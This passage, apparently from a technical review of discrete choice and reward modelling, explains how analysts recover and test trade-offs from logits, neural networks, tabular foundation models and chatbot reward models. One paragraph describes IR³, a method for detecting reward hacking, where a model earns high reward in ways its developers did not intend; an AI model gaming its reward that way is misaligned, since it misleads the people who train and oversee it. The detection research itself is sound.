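In this model, raising a train's fare can increase its ridership even though the cost coefficient is negative. Suppose θ is −3 for the fast train's effect on the slow one, and the sum inside the slow train's correction is close to zero. A higher fare that lowers the fast train's utility by 0.1 then lowers the slow train's corrected utility by about 0.15, so more people take the fast train. A train's corrected utility also no longer describes that train alone, since it depends on other trains' fares. Wong and Farooq acknowledge that the model isn't consistent with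 random utility theory, and Huch and Keane argue that giving up this theory makes it hard or impossible to infer willingness to pay reliably.

### Mixtures of networks

Aouad and Désir (2022), in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*, keep random utility but give up the linear formula. Their RUMnet calculates choice probabilities for many combinations of unobserved traits and averages them:

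$$P(i) = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{l=1}^{K} \frac{e^{N(x_i,\, \varepsilon_k(x_i),\, z,\, \nu_l(z))}}{\sum_j e^{N(x_j,\, \varepsilon_k(x_j),\, z,\, \nu_l(z))}}$$

The network N calculates utility from an option's attributes x and a customer's characteristics z. The networks $\varepsilon_k$ and $\nu_l$ supply traits missing from the data, such as how comfortable a product is or how rushed a customer is. Aouad and Désir prove that a large enough RUMnet can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like.

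Each option's utility depends only on the option and the customer, so adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. But no coefficient represents price, and N can rise with price. An analyst can calculate a trade-off ratio from the slopes of N, but it varies across products, customers and hidden traits. By contrast, a latent class logit has linear utilities, which give a readable ratio for each group. *RUM-NN* (2025) lets the analyst choose a linear or non-linear utility and any noise distribution. On the Swissmetro survey, its linear versions closely matched the standard models with Gumbel and normal noise.

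### Networks that can only slope one way

A monotonic network restricts the sign of an attribute's effect and leaves its shape free. A simple version for cost is

$$V = -\sum_h w_h \max\big(0,\; a_h \times \text{cost} + c_h(\text{other attributes})\big), \qquad w_h, a_h \geq 0$$

None of the terms in the sum can shrink when the cost rises, so a higher cost never raises utility. But there is no single coefficient to divide by, so the analyst has to calculate the slopes separately for each trip. Where all the terms are zero, cost has no effect and willingness to pay is undefined.

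The monotonic network that Wang and colleagues tested was also not very accurate. It predicted 63.1% of Swissmetro choices correctly, compared with 63.6% for a logit. On a large set of London trips, it predicted 52.6% correctly, compared with 70.8% for the logit. It was more accurate than the logit only on wearable devices, by about 1 percentage point.

### TabFM-Logit

Wang and colleagues designed TabFM-Logit to combine the accuracy of a foundation model with the trade-offs of a logit. The foundation model first predicts a probability for each option. These probabilities, called q, then enter the utility through a small neural network g:

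$$V_i = \beta \cdot x_i + g_i(q)$$

The researchers fit the model in two stages:

1. They leave out g and fit β as in an ordinary logit, with the restriction that the coefficients on time and cost must be negative.
2. They freeze β and train g to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

For the second stage, they divide the training data into five parts and have the foundation model predict each part from the other four, together with a separate validation set. Otherwise q would partly reflect the choices that g is supposed to predict.

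The proof that this preserves the trade-off ratio takes one line of calculus. If attribute j of option i changes slightly, its utility changes by

$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = \beta_j + \nabla g_i(q) \cdot \frac{\partial q}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The analyst calculates q once, from the original times and fares, and keeps it fixed when predicting the effect of a different fare. The second term is then zero, so the ratio for time and cost is $\beta_{\text{time}} / \beta_{\text{cost}}$, as in the first stage. This is true regardless of how good the foundation model is.

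If the analyst recalculates q at the new fare, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose an extra euro on the fast train lowers our traveller's utility by 0.25 directly and by another 0.15 through g, and an extra minute lowers it by 0.05 directly and by another 0.01 through g. A minute is then worth 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15 euros, or 9 euros an hour instead of 12.

The guarantee covers ratios and directions, but not the size of a response. If the log odds of choosing the fast train are 0.25, an extra euro on its price lowers its probability from 56% to 50%. If g has raised the probability to 90%, the same euro lowers it only to 87.5%. For a 10% cost increase, TabFM-Logit predicted changes in market share 48 to 90% as large as the logit's.

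### How joint training loses the cost coefficient

It may seem wasteful to freeze β when training both parts together could improve the fit. Wang and colleagues prove that joint training can make the cost coefficient impossible to identify. Suppose the analyst could work out each option's cost from q, using some function $\kappa_i(q)$. Then we can add any number c to the cost coefficient and subtract the same effect from the learned part:

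$$(\beta_{\text{cost}} + c) \times \text{cost}_i + \big[g_i(q) - c\, \kappa_i(q)\big] = \beta_{\text{cost}} \times \text{cost}_i + g_i(q)$$

The utilities stay the same, and so do all the predicted probabilities. For our traveller, these three versions fit equally well:

| Cost coefficient | Learned part, 8-euro fare | Learned part, 5-euro fare | Total effect of the two fares | Value of an hour |
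|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 and −1.25 | 12 euros |
| −0.10 | −1.20 | −0.75 | −2.00 and −1.25 | 30 euros |
| −0.40 | +1.20 | +0.75 | −2.00 and −1.25 | 7.50 euros |

Neither more data of the same kind nor testing on held-out choices would help choose between the versions. The version that training reaches depends on its starting point. A small penalty on large coefficients would select one version, but only because that version has the lowest penalty. A penalty strong enough to overcome this would shrink the coefficients and worsen the fit. L-MNL had the same problem when its network also received the attributes used in the linear part.

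In practice, q reveals costs only roughly, so the versions fit almost, but not exactly, equally well. When Wang and colleagues trained both parts together, the cost coefficient shrank to between a quarter and a third of its first-stage value on the travel datasets. The value of time on Swissmetro fell from 92 francs an hour to between 66 and 74, so the time coefficient must have shrunk by an even larger factor. On the wearables data, the cost coefficient roughly doubled, although q revealed prices better there than in the travel data. The theorem implies that the data won't determine the coefficient, but it doesn't predict which way the coefficient will move.

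A simpler model, which adds a multiple of the logarithm of q to each option's utility and fits everything jointly, did worse on trade-offs. In 16 of 50 runs, its cost coefficient went to zero, which leaves the trade-off ratio undefined. Yet it predicted choices slightly better than TabFM-Logit, so an analyst who compared only accuracy would have preferred it.

### Accuracy on people the model has not seen

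Wang and colleagues used 10,719 choices from the Swissmetro survey, 81,086 actual trips in London, and 6,362 choices between wearable devices by 728 people. Survey respondents answer several questions each, so a random split puts the same people in the training and test data. To measure accuracy on new people, the researchers kept all the choices of a person (or, in London, a household) together. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly:

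| Model | Swissmetro, Mitra | Swissmetro, TabPFN | London, Mitra | Wearables, Mitra | Wearables, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 64.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Foundation model alone | 69.8 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| Logit plus log of q, fitted jointly | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| TabFM-Logit | 70.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 66.4 |

TabFM-Logit was 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the logit and at most 1 point less accurate than the foundation model. The Swissmetro gains of 5.7 and 6.8 points are uncertain by about 3 points either way, because the test set had only 178 people. With a random split, the Swissmetro gains were 12.6 and 11.3 points, so about half of those larger gains depended on having seen other choices by the same person.

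The researchers then audited the models in three ways. They raised each cost by 1% of its range to see whether predicted demand fell, calculated trade-off ratios from similar small changes, and measured how much probability the models gave to options a person didn't have. TabFM-Logit passed all three checks by design. When cost rose, TabPFN predicted lower demand for 96.4% of Swissmetro choices, far more often than with wearables. TabPFN and Mitra failed the third check only slightly, giving unavailable options an average probability of 0.06% and 0.2%. Setting these probabilities to zero didn't change the models' accuracy.

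The trade-offs differed much more than the accuracy. These figures come from random splits for the two travel datasets:

| Model | Swissmetro, francs per hour | London public transport, pounds per hour | London driving, pounds per hour | Functions of a wearable, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 91.6 | 19.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| TabFM-Logit | 91.6 | 19.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| TasteNet, median person | 73.8 | 8.3 | 25.1 | 51.6 |
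| TabPFN alone | 72.5 | – | – | −10.5 |
| Logit plus log of Mitra's q | 83.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Logit plus log of TabPFN's q | 1.2 | – | – | 30.7 |

Taken literally, the figure for TabPFN alone means people would have to be paid $10.50 to accept a device with more functions. In the last model, people would pay $411 for a label about a device's security, compared with $15 in the logit.

Recalculating q after a price change brought some of these problems into TabFM-Logit. On Swissmetro, the predicted responses to a 10% cost increase became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, and the value of time for a typical choice changed by 10 to 38%, depending on the option and the foundation model. For driving in London, 8 of 10 runs predicted slightly more driving when its cost rose. Wang and colleagues compared these forecasts with the logit's, not with what travellers did after a real price change, so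 the study doesn't show which response size is correct.

### A preserved ratio can still be wrong

TabFM-Logit's trade-offs are only as accurate as those of its first-stage logit. For the traveller who sometimes boards the slow train out of habit, a plain logit put the value of her time at about 2 euros an hour instead of 12. Adding a foundation model's predictions in a second stage might improve the forecasts of her trips, but the estimate would still be about 2 euros an hour.

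The correction improves accuracy most where the logit predicts worst. A large improvement therefore suggests that the linear formula fails to capture something and that its ratio needs checking. The ratio may not be affected much. In simulations by Sifringer and colleagues, a misspecified logit's coefficients were off by 27% on average, but their ratio was off by only 16%. In London, however, TasteNet predicted better than the logit and estimated the value of time on public transport at less than half the logit's figure. Wang and colleagues point out that TasteNet could replace the logit in the first stage. By the same proof, the correction would then preserve each person's own ratio, including any errors in it.

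### Learning how attributes depend on each other

None of these models specify how a change in one attribute affects the others. If incomes rise, some people buy cars and move further from work, but an analyst who changes only income in a logit keeps everyone's cars and homes the same. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning a graph with arrows from one attribute to another, for example from income to car ownership.

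The model keeps the utility function and uses the graph to determine which combinations of characteristics help set each person's time and cost coefficients, so individual trade-offs can still be read, as in TasteNet. To forecast the effect of higher incomes, the model follows the graph's arrows to update car ownership and commuting distance, then recalculates the utilities and choices. The analyst can see each change as well as the final forecast.

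Yun and colleagues train the graph and the choice model together but keep the choice itself out of the graph. A person who takes the train cannot also take the car on the same trip, and a graph that included both options would show this as a link between two attributes. On the London trips and a survey from Seoul, the model predicted about as well as a logit and standard machine-learning methods. Its advantage over TabFM-Logit is that it can forecast how a change in one attribute spreads to others. Those forecasts depend on the arrows pointing the right way, and the model learns the arrows from records that don't show what happens when a person's income changes.

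## Inspecting a learned utility function after training

The models in the previous section are designed to have readable trade-offs. An ordinary neural network's trade-offs can't be read directly from its thousands of weights, because no single weight represents the effect of fare or travel time. But an analyst can give the network invented trips and record its predictions, and anyone with access to its internals can also switch parts of it off.

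### Ratios from slopes

A network has no cost coefficient, but it does have a slope at every point. The analyst raises the fare slightly, notes how much the predicted probability changes, and does the same with travel time. The ratio of the two slopes is the trade-off at that point:

$$\text{value of time} = \frac{\partial P / \partial\, \text{time}}{\partial P / \partial\, \text{cost}}$$

In a plain logit, the slopes of the choice probability P with respect to two attributes both contain the factor P(1 − P), which cancels when one slope is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of the coefficients. In a neural network, the ratio of the slopes can differ from trip to trip, so the analyst gets a distribution of trade-off values.

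*Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018) inspected a network trained on a survey in which people in Singapore chose between walking, public transport, ride hailing, driving and a driverless car. In one training run, the median value of time was a plausible 27 dollars an hour, although a sizeable share of people had negative values. The researchers then trained the same network 100 times on the same data with the same settings. Most runs predicted people's choices about equally well, but their values of time varied widely.

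Two of these runs, which predicted 60.2% and 58.6% of choices correctly, show why. In the first, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as its cost rose from $7 to $9. In the second, it began to rise once the cost passed $25, where the survey had few observations.

Dividing by a slope makes such irregularities worse. Suppose a network trained on our traveller's choices has slopes that match her true coefficients on most trips, so her time is valued at 12 euros an hour. On one trip the curve is almost flat, and an extra euro changes utility by −0.01 instead of −0.25. Her time then appears to be worth 300 euros an hour, or −300 if the change is +0.01. The predicted probabilities might hardly differ between these cases.

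A plausible median value of time can hide many negative individual values. In *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated values of time from Mitra's predictions for a sample of London trips. The median for public transport was 7.47 pounds an hour, which is within the range of published estimates, but 40% of the individual values were negative, as were 65% of those for driving. This may be because richer travellers take more expensive trips and have strong preferences about how to travel, so the model associates a high cost with being chosen.

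*Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) found that constraints during training can prevent most wrong signs. But a value can have the right sign and still be far too high or low.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Planners usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as a fare increase of 2 euros, but a slope only describes the effect of a tiny one. The analyst can vary one attribute over its whole range, hold the others fixed and plot the predictions. The curve shows any thresholds and flat stretches, which a single ratio does not.

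In the Singapore survey, the model averaged over all 100 runs sensibly predicted that driving would lose most of its share as its cost rose from about 5 to 20 dollars. Above 20 dollars, however, it predicted that fewer people would take public transport as driving became more expensive. Averaging removed much of the scatter between runs but not this error.

The size of the change also affects the estimated willingness to pay. For the yes-or-no features of wearable devices, the 1% changes that Wang and colleagues used gave a willingness to pay of about zero with Mitra. A device either has such a feature or doesn't, so switching the feature on or off is a more meaningful test. That test gave small values, some positive and some negative.

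Changing one attribute alone can also create cases that never occur, such as a trip that takes half as long over the same distance on the same train. The training data contain nothing like these cases, so the network's predictions for them are unreliable. When the data consist of sequences of decisions, the analyst can change a whole course of action instead. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) does this by comparing the rewards that a sequence and an altered version of it receive.

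The same approach works for language models, which have no written utility function to read. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models decide whether to drive over animals or swerve around them as the fuel price varies between episodes. It reports elasticities, the percentage change in an outcome when the price rises by 1%. Price had a statistically clear effect for four of six models.

An elasticity depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Suppose a model kills 10% of the animals by driving over them, and a 10% price increase raises this to 11%. The share it kills has risen by 10%, an elasticity of 1, while the share it spares has fallen from 90% to 89%, an elasticity of −0.11. *HarvestBench* reports both elasticities, and every model responded weakly to price when measured by the share spared.

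### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

Another option is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the network's predictions, and then inspect the surrogate. Training a surrogate this way is also called distillation. The network's probabilities are useful training data because they contain more information than single choices. For example, a predicted 56% chance that she takes the fast train is more informative than a record that she took it.

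The surrogate often loses the patterns that made the network accurate. Wang and colleagues trained logits to copy TabPFN and Mitra, and the copies' accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of a logit trained on the original choices. The linear formula couldn't represent whatever else the foundation models had learned, so the coefficients of such a surrogate are easy to read but reveal little about the network.

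Researchers also fit surrogates to language models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) presents each model with 240 choices between two options and fits a logit to its answers to estimate willingness to pay. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, so the logit's random term represents unobserved differences between the questions rather than random variation in a model's answers to the same question. They also swapped the order of the options and refitted the logit, because a tendency to choose whichever option comes first would distort the coefficients.

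### Daily life in Singapore

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, used a surrogate to study how people organise their days. They had one-day travel diaries from 21,936 people in Singapore. They divided the day into 96 quarter-hours and classified each person in each quarter-hour as at home, at work, at school, doing something else or travelling.

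An adversarial method based on that of Fu and colleagues trained a policy network, which gives the probability of each next activity, and a reward network, which scores each step. The policy network generated whole days for people outside the training data from characteristics such as age and employment. These days matched the real ones in 80.4% of quarter-hours, compared with 74.9% for an ordinary logit.

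Liang and colleagues then distilled a logit from the policy network. It matched 77.5% of quarter-hours, while the same logit trained on the diaries matched 75.0%, so here the surrogate did pick up something from the network. According to its coefficients, people become more likely to travel the longer they have stayed at one activity, and more likely to go home the more activities they have done that day.

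This logit describes the policy, not the reward. Its coefficient for travelling between 6 and 8 in the morning is positive, yet the reward network assigned travel the lowest average reward of all activities, and rewards were typically lowest at the moment of setting out. People travel for what they can do when they arrive. Reading the coefficient as enjoyment would repeat the error that an ordinary logit produced in the car owner's case.

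To study preferences, the researchers calculated the reward of every step in each person's day and grouped people with similar sequences of rewards. They found four clusters:

- mostly full-time students;
- mostly full-time employees;
- a mixture of students and employees who did something else in the afternoon or evening;
- mostly homemakers and retired people, who had other activities in the morning.

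The clusters plausibly describe how people spend their time, but they are weaker evidence of what people like. Employment type is an input to the reward network, so it isn't surprising that the clusters differ in employment.

Liang and colleagues also added up each person's rewards over the day. Students had the highest totals and homemakers the lowest. Women made up 20% of the top quarter and more than 70% of the bottom quarter. The researchers suggest this may be because housework gets little social recognition.

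The diaries can't support this ranking. Adding the same number to the reward for every quarter-hour of every homemaker's day wouldn't change the predicted choices, because every day has 96 quarter-hours whatever the person does. With a large enough number, homemakers would have the highest totals. Comparing rewards within one person's day is also risky, because potential shaping can move reward from one step to another without changing behaviour. The reward network includes a shaping term, and the paper doesn't specify whether the plotted rewards include it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have largely not explored how well such values match people's own perceptions.

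### Looking inside the network

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the output most. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used such a map to examine a reward network for a simple grid game. The map suggested that the network had learned something other than the true reward, and the researchers confirmed this by feeding it moves they had constructed by hand. The network's outputs closely matched the true reward on the moves it was trained on, but were quite different elsewhere.

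The hand-made moves were essential. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing programs and found that many of the explanations were subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, which then need separate tests.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network small enough to inspect part by part. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare when it can't spare everyone. The network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, but it has only two layers and 104,000 parameters. Its inputs are the counts of each of 23 kinds of characters on each side of the dilemma. It correctly predicted 77% of people's decisions in dilemmas it was not trained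 on.

The researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how a character's presence in a group changes the probability that the network favours that group, adjusting for the size of both groups:

| Character in the group | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +11 |
| Girl | +9 |
| Boy | +8 |
| Man or woman | −1 to −2 |
| Homeless person | −4 |
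| Cat | −5 |
| Old woman | −6 |
| Criminal | −10 |

Group sizes are fixed, so a cat in a group takes another character's place. The −5 means that a cat counts for less than the average character it replaces, not that the network scores a cat's death above its survival. These numbers would change if the artificial dilemmas contained a different mix of characters.

Goel and colleagues also applied attribution to single dilemmas. In one with three men on one side and three criminals on the other, the criminals received 27% of the total relevance and the men about 1% on each side. Male and female doctors received 3% each, although there were no doctors in the dilemma. This can happen because the network has an input for each kind of character, even when the number is zero, and the method can assign relevance to any input.

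They then looked for the parts of the network responsible for each bias by correlating attention patterns with biased decisions. Bias against criminals appeared mainly in the first layer, and bias favouring humans over animals mainly in the second. They suggest developers could reduce the bias against criminals by adjusting one part of the first layer. This might work, but a correlation can't show that the network relies on that part.

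Their test on individual neurons shows how large the difference can be. The researchers gave each kind of character a weight based on the network's own pairwise comparisons, then added up the weights on each side of a dilemma. They could tell which side had the higher total with 95% accuracy from 45 of the 256 neurons in the second layer. But when they switched those neurons off, the network's agreement with the totals fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always picking the more common side would have achieved 77.7%. The neurons contain the information, but the network hardly depends on them, perhaps because other neurons contain it too.

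### Rewriting a reward before plotting it

Potential shaping can make a simple reward function look complicated, but an analyst can also use it to make a learned one easier to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search all the shaped versions of a learned reward function for the most readable one. They train a network to choose the shaping numbers h(s) that minimise a measure of complexity. One measure is the average size of the rewards, which favours functions with many values near zero. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions.

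Take the man with the flat in the city and the cottage on the coast. If we minimise the average size of the four rewards, the true reward function and the shaped one both turn into the function in the last column:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the city | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Drive to the cottage | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay at the cottage | 1 | 0 | +0.47 |
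| Drive to the city | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Average size | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.24 |

The simplified version is much easier to understand than the shaped one. It describes a man who likes staying at the cottage, dislikes staying in the city and doesn't mind driving. However, it isn't the true reward function. The method selected this version because its numbers are small, and the man's choices don't favour it over the other two.

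Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a grid of 100 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal. They disguised this reward with several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons. On the grid, these still looked noisy after rewriting. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the rewritten rewards were clearly simpler but still noisy.

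Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the model learned, because shaping could not remove it. An analyst who sees a confusing plot can therefore use the method to check whether the confusion is harmless.

Later work uses simplicity to choose a reward function, not just to display one. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) let a person's rewards change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision, extending each period for as long as one reward function can explain all the choices in it. They also look for explanations that use the fewest features. Both versions rely on an assumption about the person that her choices can't confirm. For example, the first relies on her tastes rarely changing, but reward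 functions that change at every step fit her choices just as well.

### Reward models for chatbots

Reward models are harder to inspect because their inputs are texts, which have no obvious attributes to vary. A model with a single output also combines everything the raters cared about into one score. When raters disagree, the model ranks answers by their average win rate against other answers.

One way to make the score more readable is to give the model a separate output, or head, for each named quality:

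$$r(\text{answer}) = \sum_k w_k(\text{prompt})\; r_k(\text{answer})$$

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, scores answers separately on qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and a second network sets the weight of each score for each prompt. A developer can then check whether an answer scored higher overall because it was safer or because it was longer.

Like the coefficients on time and cost, the weights depend on the units, so multiplying each weight by how much that head's scores typically differ between answers is more informative. Developers also need to test whether each head measures what its name suggests. A head trained on ratings of honesty might respond to a confident tone, which a developer can check by rewriting answers in a different tone without changing their content and comparing the scores.

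An analyst can also study the comparisons themselves by describing each answer with readable features, such as its length, whether it contains a joke and whether it refuses the request, then fitting a logit to the differences between the two answers in each pair. The coefficients suggest what the raters rewarded, but a missing feature can distort them, as the missing seat did in the train example. If raters like detailed answers and the model includes only length, they will appear to like long ones. Pairs that differ in length but not in detail would separate the two effects.

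When only the finished chatbot is available, it is possible to work back to what its training rewarded. *IR³* (2026) compares the tuned chatbot with the version from before tuning, assuming that tuning raised the probability of each answer according to its reward:

$$r(\text{answer}) = c \ln \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer})} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

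Suppose tuning raised the probability of one answer from 10% to 30% and lowered that of another from 10% to 5%. The first answer's reward is then higher by c × ln 6, or about 1.8c. In practice, *IR³* trains a separate reward network to pick out the tuned chatbot's answer from a set in which all the others come from the earlier version. The aim is to detect reward hacking, where a model earns high rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Because the constant differs between prompts, the method can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts. It recovers what the training rewarded, which may differ from what the raters wanted.

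### Weighing honesty against kindness

Models from cognitive science can make the trade-offs in a language model's answers readable. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models stories in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake they have baked. Each story gives the speaker's true opinion, from 1 to 5 stars, and the language model picks one of eight replies. They then fitted a model of human politeness with three weights, for being informative, for making the listener feel good and for how the speaker wants to come across. Language models that reasoned briefly before answering presented themselves as more concerned with information, by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions to be kind or informative changed the weights in predictable ways, and more strongly than in people. When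 the researchers trained smaller models on human or synthetic feedback, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. They cite a similar finding by Brian Christian and colleagues (2026), who traced biases in reward models to the underlying language models. The fitted weights are only meaningful if the three goals are the right ones, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe language models better.

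### A checklist for reading a learned trade-off

1. **Identify the function.** Find out whether the number comes from an immediate reward, a total utility that includes the future, or a model of behaviour such as a distilled logit.
2. **Check that choices can settle the comparison.** Comparing two trains on the same trip is usually safe. Comparing different states, people or prompts requires an extra assumption, which the analyst should state and then vary.
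3. **State the units and the point.** Give the journey length, fare and type of person for which the ratio holds.
4. **Look at the slopes before dividing.** The slope for cost should be negative and clearly different from zero. Report the share of cases with the wrong sign as well as the median.
5. **Train the model again.** Use new random starting points and resampled data, and report how much the ratio varies between models that predict equally well.
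6. **Make a realistic change.** Raise the fare by an amount that occurs in the data, switch yes-or-no attributes fully on or off, and check that the prediction agrees with the ratio.
7. **Test any explanation by intervening.** Measure how closely a surrogate reproduces the network, and change or remove whatever an attribution method highlights.
8. **Compare the result with a plain logit.** If the two ratios differ, look for the threshold, interaction or omitted attribute responsible, and collect choices that would show which ratio is right.

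## Testing a recovered utility function against the decision-maker

Most checks on that list concern the fitted model, so a utility function can pass them and still describe the person poorly. Other tests compare the model with something outside it, such as a known answer, new choices, behaviour after a change or the person's own opinion. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee that the model will pass the others.

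### Recovering an answer the researcher already knows

In a planted recovery test, a researcher invents a utility function, simulates choices from it and checks whether the method recovers the original function. The test of TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices was a small example. Nowak ran a far larger one on AllotNet, the model of judgements about humanitarian aid, because there were no real data to train it on.

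Nowak first wrote down the preferences of a simulated population and kept them out of the training. The population has eight moral types, mixed in different proportions across five regions. Each type has its own weights on the seven ethical criteria and its own amount of random noise. Nowak also planted biases, including a tendency among a minority to favour people like themselves. The simulated people answered dilemmas through the same software that real participants will use, producing 5.6 million sessions and 98 million usable choices.

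AllotNet combines eight linear utility functions. A small network sets the mix for each participant based on facts such as their language, country and speed of answering. Another small network adds a correction for patterns the linear functions miss.

AllotNet passed all sixteen checks that Nowak specified in advance. It ranked the seven criteria in the right order. It also sorted the sessions into eight groups, although the training data didn't include the sessions' true types. If we label each group with its most common true type, the label is correct for 83.5% of sessions. The bias towards similar people appeared mainly in one of the eight utility functions.

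Some of these passes mean little, as Nowak acknowledges. One check was meant to show that one kind of session gives better estimates than another, but it allowed a pass even if the estimates were slightly worse, and the actual difference was close to zero. Another check passed even though the estimated regional difference in preferences was larger than the planted one. Seven of the sixteen checks concern other parts of the system, such as its predictions of how aid affects a household.

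The main limitation is that the simulated people fit AllotNet's assumptions. Their utilities are weighted sums of the criteria and they come in eight types, matching AllotNet's eight weighted sums. The test therefore couldn't show how well the method would describe people who treat having dependents as a yes-or-no matter. The real study will also be much smaller, with several thousand comparisons for each group of participants. A common guideline is to have at least 50 observations per network weight, so the correction network alone, with 2,353 weights, would need almost 118,000. Nowak plans to compare AllotNet with a hierarchical Bayes model, which needs less data.

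A more demanding test simulates choices that break the method's assumptions. A plain logit passes if we simulate our traveller's choices with the logit rule, but fails badly if we add her habit of sometimes boarding the slow train. A researcher who ran only the first simulation would miss this. A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a method that can't recover the utility function when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to recover it from real choices.

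### Predicting choices the model has not seen

With real people, the usual test is to fit a model to some of their choices and predict the rest. Even a perfect model will make mistakes if people choose partly at random. AllotNet predicted 70.6% of the simulated choices correctly, and Nowak warns that a much more accurate model would be fitting noise. Our traveller takes the fast train on 56% of mornings at the original fares, so someone who knew her utility function exactly could correctly predict only 56% of those trips.

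A badly wrong utility function can be just as accurate as the true one. Suppose a model gives the fast train a probability of 90%. Like the true utility function, it predicts the fast train every morning and is right 56% of the time. A better score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. This is −0.69 for the true utility function and −1.07 for the wrong one, and scores closer to zero are better. But no score can distinguish two utility functions that imply the same probabilities for every choice in the test, like the two reward functions for the man with the cottage.

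A test on randomly chosen pairs may barely distinguish two models that make different predictions. Suppose two models of the same person disagree about 5% of all pairs of patients. Their accuracy can't differ by more than 5 percentage points, and only about five pairs in a random test of 100 would help to choose between them. An analyst would learn far more by asking the person about 100 pairs on which the models disagree, because every answer would favor one model over the other. This would be a good way to compare the kidney models of Cousins and colleagues, whose accuracy on randomly held-out choices hardly differed.

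Which choices to hold out depends on what the model is for. If it has to predict the choices of new people, the people in the test should be absent from the training data. Otherwise, a flexible model can partly identify someone from their age, income and usual trips, and reproduce their earlier answers. This could explain why TabFM-Logit's advantage on the Swissmetro survey shrank with new people. Nowak plans to compare the aid models on participants absent from all of their training data, and to check whether choices with a predicted probability of 70% occur 70% of the time.

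If the model is meant to describe one person, her later choices make a better test than other people's. Randomly splitting her choices into training and test sets mixes earlier and later ones, which hides any change in her preferences.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

The BART forecast was a harder test than predicting more choices of the same kind. Researchers fitted models of commuting choices to data from workers sampled before BART opened, then compared the predictions with the choices of workers sampled afterwards. Nobody in the earlier sample could have taken BART, so the models had to predict its use from features it shared with other ways of travelling, such as time and cost.

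BART's own forecast was much worse than McFadden's. According to Access Magazine, it anticipated 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400. In a lecture on receiving the Nobel prize in economics in 2000, McFadden gave the full comparison for 631 workers:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
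| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The model was off by 2.7 percentage points for buses and 4.1 for driving alone, so its near-perfect figure for BART was partly luck. A model can also predict the correct share while being wrong about who will ride, but this one identified riders reasonably well. The average predicted probability of taking BART was 29% for the 39 workers who took it and about 5% for everyone else, though this still gave the actual riders, on average, a 71% chance of travelling some other way.

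One successful forecast is also a small sample. Access Magazine reports that few later forecasts for rail systems in other cities came close to the actual numbers, even though forecasters had access to McFadden's models. Those errors are evidence against the models only if the forecasters used them.

An experiment provides a cleaner test, because it shows what would have happened without the change. In the late 1990s, the Mexican government's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school. In the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages started early and 186 had to wait. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) modelled parents' decisions about schooling and having children, fitted the model to families in the waiting villages, and used it to predict the effect of the payments.

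These families had never been paid to send a child to school, but doing so meant giving up the wage the child could have earned, and this wage varied. A payment makes up for part of the lost wage, so the model could treat it much like a lower wage. The predicted effects of the payment broadly matched those in the experiment.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to find a payment schedule that they expected to raise average schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment didn't include that schedule, so the evidence for it is less direct. Rawat and Rust describe such simulations as "crash testing" a policy before anyone adopts it.

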